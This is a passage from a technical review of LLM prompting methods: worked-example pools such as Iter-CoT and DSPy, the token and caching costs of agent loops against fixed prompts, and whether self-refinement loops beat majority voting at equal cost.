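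The benefit was smaller for GPT-4, the strongest model tested. On four of the datasets, Iter-CoT with labels raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's average from 46.3% to 61.2% and GPT-4's from 89.5% to 93.1%.

### Choosing examples from the pool

Drawing examples at random is the simplest way to use a pool, and in Sun and colleagues' test it did about as well as the other methods. Averaged over GSM8K and the date questions, random selection scored 79.8%, selection by similarity to the query 79.5%, and selection of the examples with the most complex reasoning 80.5%. These differences mean little because they come from two datasets, one with only 300 questions.

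A single random draw can still be unlucky. Shum and colleagues had a model write reasoning for labelled questions and kept 100 examples with correct answers. Five random draws from this pool varied widely in accuracy, although on some datasets their average beat hand-written examples. Their method, Automate-CoT, therefore learns which examples to use. Each place in the prompt has a set of probabilities, one for every example in the pool. The program samples I sets of examples, T₁ to T_I, and measures the model's loss L on training questions with each, where a lower loss means that the model gave the right answer a higher probability. For place i, it then estimates the gradient

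g_i = 1/(I − 1) · Σ_k (L(T_k) − L̄) ∇ log P(t_i)

where L̄ is the average loss over the samples and P(t_i) is the probability of the example that the sample put in place i. Moving the probabilities against this gradient makes an example more likely if it appeared in sets that did better than average. Over eleven datasets, this raised average accuracy from 68.0% with hand-written examples to 70.6% with one OpenAI model, and from 74.2% to 76.9% with another. It needs 100 labelled questions for training, another 100 for validation, and access to the model's token probabilities.

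Wrong reasoning in the examples, which is Auto-CoT's explanation, doesn't fully account for the problems with selection by similarity. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, using reasoning supplied by the datasets. Similar examples still did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones. Chung and colleagues suggest that two questions can look alike but need different methods, in which case a correct solution to one is a bad guide to the other.

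A worked example is probably most useful when it shares a method with the new question, which is hard to detect from the question's wording. This would fit ReAct's need for examples of the same task type on ALFWorld, where two household tasks of the same type call for nearly the same sequence of actions. Two geometry problems about triangles, however, may have little else in common.

### Bootstrapped demonstrations in DSPy

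*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a programming framework that turned pool building into a routine software step. A developer specifies the input and output of each step in a program, such as a question and an answer, and supplies some training inputs and a metric for scoring the output. The framework then constructs the prompts.

DSPy's basic method is called BootstrapFewShot. The software runs the program on training inputs, usually without examples at first, and records the input and output of every model call. If the final output passes the metric, the recorded calls become demonstrations for their respective steps; otherwise, the software discards them. The developer needs at most labels for the final answers, not for the intermediate steps. The software can also try different combinations of demonstrations and keep the one that scores best on a validation set.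 A program with good demonstrations can then serve as the teacher for another round or for a smaller model.

On GSM8K, Khattab and colleagues used 200 questions for training and 300 for development. A chain-of-thought program with GPT-3.5 scored 50.0% on the development questions without examples, 63.0% with plain question-and-answer pairs, 78.6% with human-written reasoning and 80.3% with bootstrapped demonstrations. On the official test set, it scored 72.4% with human-written reasoning and 72.9% with bootstrapped demonstrations. Bootstrapping took minutes to tens of minutes, so it mainly reduced human effort. The same method can produce example runs for an agent loop. With GPT-3.5, two rounds of it raised ReAct's score on HotpotQA from 20.3% to 39.0%, compared with 33.0% for human-written runs.

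BootstrapFewShot is a simpler filter than Iter-CoT. It keeps successful runs and does not try to repair failed ones, so its examples tend to come from questions the model can already answer. Iter-CoT's tests suggest that such examples are less useful, though none of these studies compared the two methods directly.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Early models could take only a few examples at once. GPT-3's limit was 2,048 tokens, and eight worked maths problems filled a good part of that. Once models could accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, a builder could put much of the pool into every prompt. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. In a variant called reinforced in-context learning, the model writes several chains of reasoning for each question, and the builder keeps those that reach the correct answer.

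Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, repeated the reasoning tests with GPT-4.1. Going from 8 examples to 100 or 150 raised average accuracy from 87.1% to 91.0% on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. These were the only tasks in the collection that had gained more than a point in a trial run, so the average overstates the general benefit. Extra examples did not help GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, on a harder set of maths problems, or on a set of graduate-level science questions. On the harder maths problems, the accuracy of a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 86.3% to 82.3% when it had 400 examples instead of 8. Some of the losses came from answers in the wrong format, perhaps because the long prompt made the models less likely to follow the required one.

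Honda and colleagues think that the model already has enough knowledge of maths and science, while the tasks that benefited depend more on patterns particular to the dataset. One such task is identifying the type of error in a translation. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) had similarly found that more examples steadily improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on date questions and translation errors, but not on two tasks that required more reasoning.

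The long prompts may be unnecessary even where they help. Honda and colleagues showed the model the full set of examples once and asked it to write a short "cheat sheet" for the difficult ones. With this sheet and two examples, accuracy on the eight tasks was 90.0%, and the average prompt shrank from 42,461 tokens to 2,036. A person can also read and edit the sheet. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, the sheet included advice to rely on common sense even when the right answer was "ambiguous". Replacing that advice with an instruction against it raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%.

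### Pools with models from 2024 onwards

A pool of worked examples now does little to improve accuracy on standard maths problems. When Jin and Lu tested GPT-4o on GSM8K, it scored 92.3% with no examples, 90.9% with hand-written examples, 91.9% with Auto-CoT and 92.4% with ECHO.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across several families of open models. They also found that common scoring programs for GSM8K counted some right answers as wrong, because the programs take the last number in a reply as the answer and models working without examples often mark their answer differently. With the scoring fixed, recent models did at least as well without examples as with them in most cases, whichever of seven methods selected the examples. Replacing half the text of the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest model,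 which suggests that it made little use of them.

After the scoring was corrected, examples still improved the reasoning of older or very small models, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The scoring fault therefore casts doubt mainly on older comparisons of prompts with and without examples. It should matter less for Iter-CoT's lead over hand-written examples, since both kinds of example show the model how to present an answer.

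Reasoning models may make better use of large pools than other models do. Chung and colleagues gave models up to 128 worked examples. Results for non-reasoning models were erratic, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse as the number of examples grew. For the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its internal reasoning became 24% shorter. With GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these tests, the same increase in examples raised accuracy from 80.5% to 85.7% on detective stories and from 89.6% to 91.5% on number theory, but did not improve it on geometry.

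Chung and colleagues' claim that the models learn methods from the examples is less certain. In one test, they kept all the questions and answers but gave every example the reasoning from the first one. Qwen3-14B still improved to 70.6% with 128 examples, so about half of its gain did not depend on reasoning that matched each question. The smaller Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain.

Chung and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between random orders as the number of examples grew, and they proposed arranging the examples so that each leads smoothly to the next. They represent each example as a vector e_i and measure the angle θ_i between the step from e_{i−1} to e_i and the step from e_i to e_{i+1}. A smooth order has a small total angle, Σθ_i. Arranging 64 geometry examples this way raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8%, but with 128 examples the gain was only 0.2 points.

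Results from Chung and colleagues support the idea of letting the model write its own examples, as Auto-CoT and Iter-CoT do. Models generally did better with their own reasoning than with reasoning from the dataset or a stronger model. The researchers think this is because a model can follow its own style more easily. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B, so it may fade as models improve.

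## What does each approach cost, and when does a pool pay for itself?

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) splits the cost of an agent into fixed and variable parts. A developer pays fixed costs once, for example while searching for a good prompt, and variable costs on every query, depending on the number of input and output tokens. A loop's costs are mostly variable, while a pool adds a fixed cost to lower the variable one. With plausible numbers, a pool that costs $10 to build pays for itself after between 700 and 4,200 queries, depending mainly on prompt caching.

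### The loop's bill

A loop starts with a fixed prompt of P tokens, which holds the instructions and usually some examples. Each step then adds d tokens, the model's reply and whatever the tool returned, and every later call resends them. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + d, the third P + 2d, and so on. Over T steps this adds up to

input = T·P + d·T(T − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with its square.

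A six-step query with a 1,500-token prompt and 400 new tokens per step uses 9,000 + 6,000 = 15,000 input tokens, ignoring the question's own tokens. If the model writes 100 tokens per step, the output is 600 tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the query costs 1.8 cents, of which 1.5 cents is input. Twelve steps would bring the input to 44,400 tokens, almost three times as much.

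The formula agrees well with real runs. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The average run took 40 steps and left a record of 48,400 tokens, about 4,400 of them initial instructions, so d is about 1,100. The formula gives 1.03 million input tokens, and the measured total was 1.0 million. The model therefore read each token of the record about twenty times on average.

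Reflexion clears most of its history before each new attempt, so three attempts cost about three times as much as one. A single run three times as long that kept its whole history could cost up to nine times as much as one attempt.

### The pool's bill and the break-even number

A pool costs B to build. Suppose each later prompt holds eight examples of 300 tokens each, 2,400 tokens in all, and the model writes a 300-token answer. At the same prices, that comes to 0.39 cents. The break-even number is the build cost divided by the saving per query:

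n = B / (c_loop − c_pool)

With B = $10, this is 10 / (0.0180 − 0.0039), or about 709 queries.

These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes the pool's answers are as good as the loop's. B should be the difference between the two build costs, since someone has to write and test the loop's prompts too.

A $10 build cost is probably too high for the simplest version of Iter-CoT and too low for a thorough one. In the revision experiment on GSM8K, the model first answered about 22% of the training questions wrong and then corrected them. A builder who needs eight such examples would have to try about 37 questions. With up to six rounds of revision for questions the model keeps getting wrong, that takes 100 to 150 calls, which should cost well under a dollar at the prices above. The pool would then pay for itself within about 70 queries. Running all 7,473 training questions through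 the same procedure would take more than 20,000 calls and probably cost tens of dollars. In either case, an hour of a person's time checking the examples could easily cost more than the tokens.

The loop can also incur charges other than tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists web search at $10 per 1,000 searches, on top of the tokens. Five searches would add 5 cents to the loop in the example, nearly three times its token cost, and lower the break-even number to about 156. The pool saves this money only if the question doesn't need the searches, because worked examples can show the model how to reason about a person's date of birth but don't contain the date.

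A pool can also cost more per query than the loop, in which case it never pays for itself. In the example, this happens once the prompt exceeds 16,500 tokens. Honda and colleagues tested prompts with 100 or more examples, which averaged 42,461 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, the input alone would cost 4.2 cents per query, more than twice as much as the six-step loop. Their cheat sheet, which cut the prompt to about 2,000 tokens, would bring the cost below the loop's.

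### How prompt caching changes the result

Most of the text a loop sends has already been processed by the model. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the processed form of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of reading cached text as 10% of the normal input price for most models, 5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.2. Storing text costs 25% more than normal input. The stored text lasts five minutes, and each use renews it for free.

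If r is the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price, the loop's input costs as much as

r·[T·P + d·(T − 1)(T − 2)/2] + d·(T − 1)

tokens at full price. This assumes that the fixed prompt is already in the cache and ignores the charge for storing text. The bracket contains everything the model has seen before, including the term that grows with the square of the number of steps. Only the d·(T − 1) new tokens cost the full price. In the example, 13,000 of the 15,000 input tokens are repeats, so at r = 0.1 the input costs as much as 3,300 tokens rather than 15,000.

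The pool's fixed prompt also gets cheaper, but the saving is smaller. The table shows the cost per 1,000 queries in four cases, with a $10 build cost and r = 0.1.

| Case | Loop | Pool | Saving | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $18.00 | $3.90 | $14.10 | 709 |
| Frequent queries, same examples every time | $6.30 | $1.74 | $4.56 | 2,190 |
| Queries far apart, so caching works only within a run | $7.65 | $3.90 | $3.75 | 2,670 |
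| Frequent queries, new examples for each one | $6.30 | $3.90 | $2.40 | 4,170 |

Adding the 25% charge for storing the loop's new text would lower the second break-even number to about 1,980, which wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

The last row follows from how caches find a match. The new prompt must be identical to the stored text from the first token, and everything after the first difference counts as new. Fixed examples at the start of the prompt always match. If a program picks different examples for each question, or just shuffles the same eight, the prompts differ almost from the beginning. The program can still put its general instructions first and have those cached, but the examples are usually longer. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also warns developers that changing the start of a prompt causes a cache miss.

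Choosing examples for each query adds work, so it is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy enough. In the Iter-CoT tests, random selection did about as well as selection by similarity, so fixed examples look like the better default.

Low traffic is mainly a problem for the pool. A loop's calls usually follow one another within seconds, so each can reuse what the last one cached, even if the program handles only one query a day. A pool benefits from caching only if another query arrives before the cache expires. With a five-minute cache, that takes about 288 evenly spaced queries a day. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, but storing text in it costs twice the normal input price.

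### Real prices and cache rules

The prices in the example match those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs $1 per million input tokens, $5 per million output tokens and $0.10 per million cached tokens. But Anthropic doesn't cache prompts of fewer than 4,096 tokens on that model. The loop's longest prompt has 3,500 tokens and the pool's has 2,400, so neither would be cached, and the break-even number would stay at 709.

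On Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, the minimum is 512 tokens, so both prompts qualify. Its prices are exactly a tenth of Haiku 4.5's for prompts up to 100,000 tokens. The break-even number is about 2,190 if the build cost also falls to a tenth, and about 21,900 if the build cost stays at $10.

As cached text gets cheaper, the loop's repeated reading adds less to its cost. If the provider charged nothing for cached text, the loop in the example would still cost $5.00 per 1,000 queries, for new tool results and the model's replies. The pool would cost $1.50 per 1,000, all for answers, and would need about 2,860 queries to repay $10. It would save money only because the model writes less and reads no tool results, which is a much weaker argument for a pool than the one about repeated calls in the Iter-CoT paper.

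### Measured savings from caching

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the effect on research agents that answer questions by searching the web. Each agent had a fixed prompt of 10,000 tokens and ran 40 sessions under each condition. For comparison, the researchers put a unique code at the start of the prompt, which prevented any match. A developer who puts the current time at the top of a prompt prevents matches by accident.

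With the best setting for each model, caching reduced costs by about 80% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Caching only the fixed prompt usually worked about as well as caching the whole conversation, because the fixed prompt was large compared with the rest. This may differ for agents that read long files, because their history soon becomes longer than the fixed prompt.

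A rough calculation gives a similar saving for the coding runs that Xiao and colleagues analysed, which used Claude Sonnet 4. At that model's prices, 1.03 million input tokens and 13,700 output tokens cost $3.31 without caching and about $0.68 with perfect caching.

Another way to lower the bill is to shorten the history. Xiao and colleagues had a cheaper model remove text that the agent no longer needed from earlier steps. In one run, it cut step 19, which contained a long list of passed software tests, from 1,995 tokens to 259. In a 40-step run, the full version would have been sent to the agent's model another 21 times, for a total of about 42,000 tokens. Across two models and two benchmarks, the method cut input tokens by 40% to 60% without hurting the agent's performance, but it cut total cost by only 21% to 36%. Cost fell less than token use partly because the calls to the cheaper model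 add to the bill. Editing the history also invalidates the cache from that point on, so trimming loses some of the savings from caching.

### What agents cost in practice

The most useful comparison gives a loop and a single call the same questions and the same model. *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) does this for four classification tasks on software projects, such as deciding whether a reviewer's comment discusses a security flaw. For the single call, Härtel chose the relevant documents and put them in the prompt, while in the loop the model ran commands to look for what it needed. Accuracy was mostly similar.

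| Model and method | Cost per item | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single call | $0.026 | 5.1 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loop (built-in tool calls) | $0.085 | 29.3 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loop (commands written as text) | $0.067 | 25.4 s |
| Mistral Large 3, single call | $0.0044 | 6.0 s |
| Mistral Large 3, loop | $0.0051 | 21.3 s |

The loops cost between 1.2 and 3.2 times as much as the single calls, less than the factor of 4.6 in the worked example, partly because the loops used commands that return a few lines instead of a whole file. The single calls had to include everything that might matter, and their cost rose with the size of the documents. Above about 30,000 tokens, the cheaper of the two Claude loops cost less than a single call. Caching, which Härtel had not tuned, saved 35% to 40% on the Claude loops.

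Mistral's loop took 5.7 steps on average but cost only 16% more than one call, so many calls don't necessarily cost many times as much. The single calls contained documents but no worked examples, so the experiment measures the extra cost of a loop, not the cost of a pool.

Other comparisons give far larger ratios. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that eight models working on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round code reasoning task. That ratio reflects the difference between the tasks more than the effect of loops, since fixing a bug in a large project takes much more work than answering a short question about code. Total input grows quadratically when each step adds a steady number of tokens, which is much slower than the exponential growth Bai and colleagues describe.

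They also found that input dominated the cost of these agents, even with caching. But in the worked example with caching, output makes up nearly half of the loop's cost. A coding agent reads long files and test results and writes comparatively little, so a builder should probably measure d for the actual task before using the formula.

### How much costs vary between queries

A pool's cost per query is easy to predict because the prompt has a fixed length and only the answer varies. The number of steps in a loop depends on what the model finds along the way. This variation makes the bill uncertain and also raises its average, because total input grows faster than the number of steps, so long runs add more tokens than short runs save. If half the queries take three steps and half take nine, instead of all taking six, the average input rises from 15,000 to 16,800 tokens. In general, the extra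 input is d/2 times the variance of T, where T is the number of steps and d is the number of tokens each step adds to the next prompt.

Token use by real coding agents varies widely. Bai and colleagues ran every problem four times with each model. The run of a problem that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest on average, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The problem with the highest average use took about 7 million more tokens than the problem with the lowest. Agents did more repeated viewing and editing of the same files in runs that used more tokens.

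Token use seems hard to predict. Experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer correlated only weakly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own token use, the estimates were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

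Agents also used more tokens on problems they could not solve. On 100 problems that all eight models failed, Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on the 230 problems that all of them solved. For GPT-5, the difference was less than half a million. A step limit caps this waste but also stops some runs that would have succeeded.

A test run seems to predict cost better than an estimate does. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that one eleven-cent run predicted the cost of the same task under other conditions with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a measurement. The study also found that replacing a full task specification with a plain description increased the number of steps by 16.4% and token use by 29.7%. The increase in token use fits the formula, which predicts 16% to 35%, depending on how much of the input is history. Token use varied by a factor of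 only 1.34 between identical runs, so the thirtyfold differences are probably rare.

The number of queries at which a pool breaks even depends on the loop's average cost per query. A sample of a few dozen queries could easily miss the expensive runs, making that average too low and the pool look less attractive than it is.

### Waiting time

A loop's calls run one after another, so the user waits for every model reply and tool result, but for only one reply with a pool.

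In Härtel's experiment, the loops took roughly four to six times as long as single calls. Time increased more than cost for both models, especially for Mistral, whose loop took 3.6 times as long but cost only 16% more. An extra half a minute matters in a chat but hardly at all in an overnight job, and Härtel treats time as secondary because such classifications can run in parallel.

Caching shortens the wait only a little. In tests by Lumer and colleagues, it cut the time to the first token by 6% to 31%, again with the best setting for each model. Caching the whole conversation made GPT-4o 9% slower, possibly because it took time to store text that no later session would use. Caching does not speed up the writing of the reply.

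Anthropic charges double for a faster version of Opus 5.5 and gives a 50% discount on requests that can wait for batch processing. The discount suits pools because a builder can send the training questions in one batch and each round of revisions in another. This halves the pool's token cost and therefore its break-even number. A loop could also use batch processing, but it would have to wait for a new batch at every step. Anthropic's hosted agents don't qualify for the discount.

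### Iter-CoT's longer examples

In *Enhancing Chain-of-Thoughts Prompting with Iterative Bootstrapping in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues say that Iter-CoT costs the same at inference as the other prompting methods they tested. It makes the same number of calls but uses more tokens. Their appendix reports that Iter-CoT's reasoning chains are significantly longer than those of other methods on three datasets, which they present as evidence that the chains are more thorough. Using these longer chains as examples lengthens the prompt for every query.

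For the age puzzle about Jolyn and Leon, Iter-CoT's reasoning has about 110 words, while the plain step-by-step answer has about 30. This is only one case, and the plain answer was wrong. If each of eight examples were 100 tokens longer, the prompt would grow by 800 tokens, adding 0.08 cents per query at $1 per million tokens, or 0.008 cents with caching. In the worked example, the break-even number would rise from 709 to about 752.

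Longer answers could add even more to the cost. Models tend to imitate their examples, so longer examples may lead to longer answers, and output costs five times as much as input. An extra 100 tokens in the answer would cost 0.05 cents, and caching would not reduce that. So the claim of no added cost is wrong, but the added cost is small compared with that of a loop.

### An experiment with shorter examples

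Kapoor and colleagues showed in 2024 that choosing shorter examples can reduce this cost. They used DSPy to build programs that search Wikipedia for the documents needed to answer HotpotQA questions. By default, DSPy put up to eight examples in every prompt, which made the program more accurate but much more expensive than one without examples.

The researchers then searched for settings that kept accuracy high while using as few example tokens as possible. They varied how many examples to use, which ones, whether to include formatting instructions, and how much randomness to allow in the model's replies. They used 50 questions to collect candidate examples, another 50 to compare settings, and a separate 200 for testing.

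Compared with the default programs, the cost per query fell by 53% with GPT-3.5, at similar accuracy, and by 41% with Llama-3-70B. For both models, the savings had covered the cost of the search after 1,350 queries.

That figure of 1,350 is the point at which a well-chosen set of examples repaid the cost of the extra search. Both programs used examples and made several calls, so it can't be compared with the break-even numbers above, which measure when a pool repays the cost of replacing a loop. The result is also mainly of historical interest now. Where caching applies, it lowers the price of the same tokens that the search removed, so a similar search today would take longer to pay for itself.

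### Falling prices and new models

A fall in token prices doesn't by itself change the break-even number. If tokens become ten times cheaper for both builder and user, B and the saving per query fall together, so their ratio stays the same. The break-even number rises if B includes a cost that doesn't fall, such as a person's time, or if the builder paid before the price fell.

The second case can easily happen. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists the model's prices at its October 2025 launch as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. By early December 2026, Haiku 5.5 cost a tenth of that. Someone who spent $10 on a pool for the older model and moved it to the newer one after a few queries would need about 7,090 queries, instead of 709, to recover the money without caching.

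Prices may keep falling at a similar rate. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the costs of the loop and the pool both follow this trend, each month's savings are worth less than the last. With N queries a year and a saving of s per query today, the total saving over all future time is

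s·N / ln 13 ≈ 0.39·s·N

However long the pool stays in use, its total savings can never exceed about 4.7 months of savings at today's rate. The pool in the example needs at least 1,820 queries a year to recover $10 without caching, or about 5,600 with caching and fixed examples. That is only about 5 or 15 queries a day, so the limit matters little for busy services. At 2,500 queries a year without caching, the time to break even rises from 3.4 months to about 6.

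This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the user always switches immediately to the cheapest model that does the job. Someone who stays with one model saves the same amount on every query as long as the model's price doesn't change. Haiku 4.5, for example, cost the same in October 2026 as it had a year earlier.

However, a builder can stay with one model only while the provider offers it. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4 as released in May 2025, and by December 2026 Anthropic had retired it from its own platforms. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4. A builder does not have to follow every release, but a pool's model will probably be withdrawn within a year or two.

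The examples can be reused with a new model but may not help it as much, since Chung and colleagues found that models generally do better with reasoning they wrote themselves. The builder should at least test the old pool against a prompt with no examples, and may have to build a new pool. Building one might cost a few dollars with an automatic method and a set of labelled questions, but any checking by hand must be redone.

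## Does a loop beat simpler ways of spending the same tokens?

On problems with a single checkable answer, loops usually don't beat simpler ways of spending the same tokens. Loops often beat a single answer, but they use several times as many tokens, and extra tokens can raise accuracy without any feedback, as they do in self-consistency. When researchers gave independent attempts as many tokens as a loop, the attempts mostly did as well or better. Loops may be more worthwhile for models trained to check and revise their answers. Results for loops that search for facts are harder to interpret.

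### Matching the cost

A loop is worth its cost only if it beats a vote among as many independent attempts as the same tokens would buy.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) set the precedent for this kind of test. It allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. That was enough for 20 independent attempts with self-consistency, ten Reflexion attempts with nine notes between them, or three rounds of multi-agent debate, in which six copies of a model read each other's answers and then answer again. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, self-consistency usually did best across five datasets and roughly tied on HotpotQA. Reflexion did worst of the three.

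The exception was Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones. On Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 beat voting by a wide margin because voting stopped improving early, but with GPT-3.5 it did worse than voting.

The result also depends on which tokens count. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a procedure for checking maths solutions wrote about 44,800 tokens per problem and read 71,600, while one solution attempt wrote 5,300 and read 800. Checking therefore used about as many tokens as 8 attempts if only output counts, or 19 if input counts equally. At the previous section's example prices, where an output token costs five times as much as an input token, checking would cost about as much as 11 attempts. Counting only output favours loops, because they reread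 a lot of text.

### Mirzaei's test on maths problems

Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no margins of error. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) repeated the comparison using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The test used 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500 (a set of competition problems).

For each question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent solutions and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to measure the accuracy of voting with every number of attempts from one to 16. Mirzaei then counted the tokens that each of seven methods generated, including criticisms and notes, and compared the method with voting at the same number of tokens. The seven included a single chain of thought, Self-Refine, two versions of Reflexion and multi-agent debate. Only four of them were run on the largest model, so there were 36 comparisons.

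No method was reliably better than voting, and in ten of the 36 comparisons the method tested was reliably worse. In all ten, the model had to inspect its own output, either to rewrite an answer or to choose among several. These results are corrected for the number of methods tested on each model and benchmark. Under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only the two largest losses remained reliable, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single result.

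The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last column gives the difference in percentage points with its 95% interval.

| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Voting at the same cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one chain of thought | 88.7 | 291 | 90.1 | −1.5 (−4.1 to +1.0) |
| GSM8K, Self-Refine | 88.7 | 1,374 | 92.3 | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
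| GSM8K, forced Reflexion | 87.3 | 1,885 | 92.9 | −5.5 (−10.2 to −1.2) |
| MATH-500, one chain of thought | 66.7 | 543 | 67.9 | −1.2 (−5.3 to +2.7) |
| MATH-500, Self-Refine | 66.7 | 2,627 | 73.0 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| MATH-500, forced Reflexion | 63.3 | 3,206 | 73.5 | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |

Self-Refine scored the same as a single chain of thought on both benchmarks but used nearly five times as many tokens. The two methods also tied in three of the four tests on smaller models. Most likely the model rarely changed its final answer, which would fit Madaan and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own maths drafts. The same tokens would have been enough for about five independent attempts.

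"Forced Reflexion" is Mirzaei's own variant of Reflexion. In the study's version of the published method, the model first labels its answer right or wrong and retries only if the label is wrong. The smallest model labeled all its answers right, so it never reflected, and Reflexion became a single chain of thought. To test whether reflection would help if it happened, Mirzaei removed this check and made the model reflect and retry three times. The losses in the table are therefore evidence against compulsory reflection. With the check in place, Reflexion scored about the same as voting, though Mirzaei ran that version only on the two smaller models.

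Mirzaei's cap of 1,024 tokens per reply probably exaggerated the losses on MATH-500, because it cut off some long solutions. Voting can still produce an answer if a few of the attempts finish, but a method with a single final answer fails if that reply is cut off. On the 109 questions that every method finished, Self-Refine's deficit with the largest model shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

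Maths problems also suit voting unusually well. Self-Refine's largest gains came on open-ended tasks where voting is impossible. Mirzaei accepts that self-criticism may well beat the weaker alternatives for those tasks, such as picking one attempt arbitrarily.

### Why independent attempts do well

Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time, and with more attempts the figure approaches 100%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five is right 32% of the time, and more attempts lower that figure further.

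With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that the number of attempts needed grows as 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the number of attempts. Voting therefore needs few attempts when the right answer is much more likely than any wrong one, and far more when the gap is small.

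Each attempt in a loop depends on earlier ones, because the model sees what it wrote before. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared independent attempts with the same number of successive revisions on competition maths and programming problems, using Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The independent attempts did better, even when the revising model received the error messages from its failed programs. However, the independent attempts also had some help from program output, because the researchers chose the attempt that passed the most tests.

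Gu and colleagues tested possible causes of the gap. Voting over the successive revisions didn't close it. Long prompts didn't seem to be the cause either, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a question left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy unchanged. But the models reasoned far less when they were given an earlier solution, and often produced nearly the same one again. On one maths problem with the answer 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth solutions, with almost identical working. On maths, simply asking the models to answer again worked better than asking them to find and fix mistakes.

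This comparison holds the number of solutions equal, but not necessarily the number of tokens. The models reasoned less in later rounds, so the loops probably generated fewer tokens, which may explain some of their disadvantage.

Rereading can also leave less room to reason. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, consider a model with a fixed window of W tokens for reading and writing together. If the question takes q tokens, the previous draft m and other overhead c, then a round of self-refinement has

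g = W − q − m − c

tokens left for new reasoning. An independent attempt has m tokens more. Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea mainly on debate, where each model has several other answers to read. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons with the same window and number of models. The gap was largest with tight windows and nearly disappeared with loose ones, so this cost should matter much less for current models that accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

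### Loops that search

A loop that only rereads its own text gains no new facts. A search can supply a fact that the model doesn't know, which no number of votes can do. The comparisons on maths are therefore weak evidence about ReAct with a search engine.

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) starts with such a loop and compares ways of using more tokens on it. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash with its internal reasoning switched off. The agent could search Wikipedia for HotpotQA and FEVER, and had a calculator for GSM8K. Each table cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per question, including input.

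| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReAct run | 38.3%, 9,162 | 62.2%, 3,508 | 75.7%, 3,720 |
| One run, then one revision | 39.2%, 12,399 | 63.7%, 5,996 | 85.9%, 4,752 |
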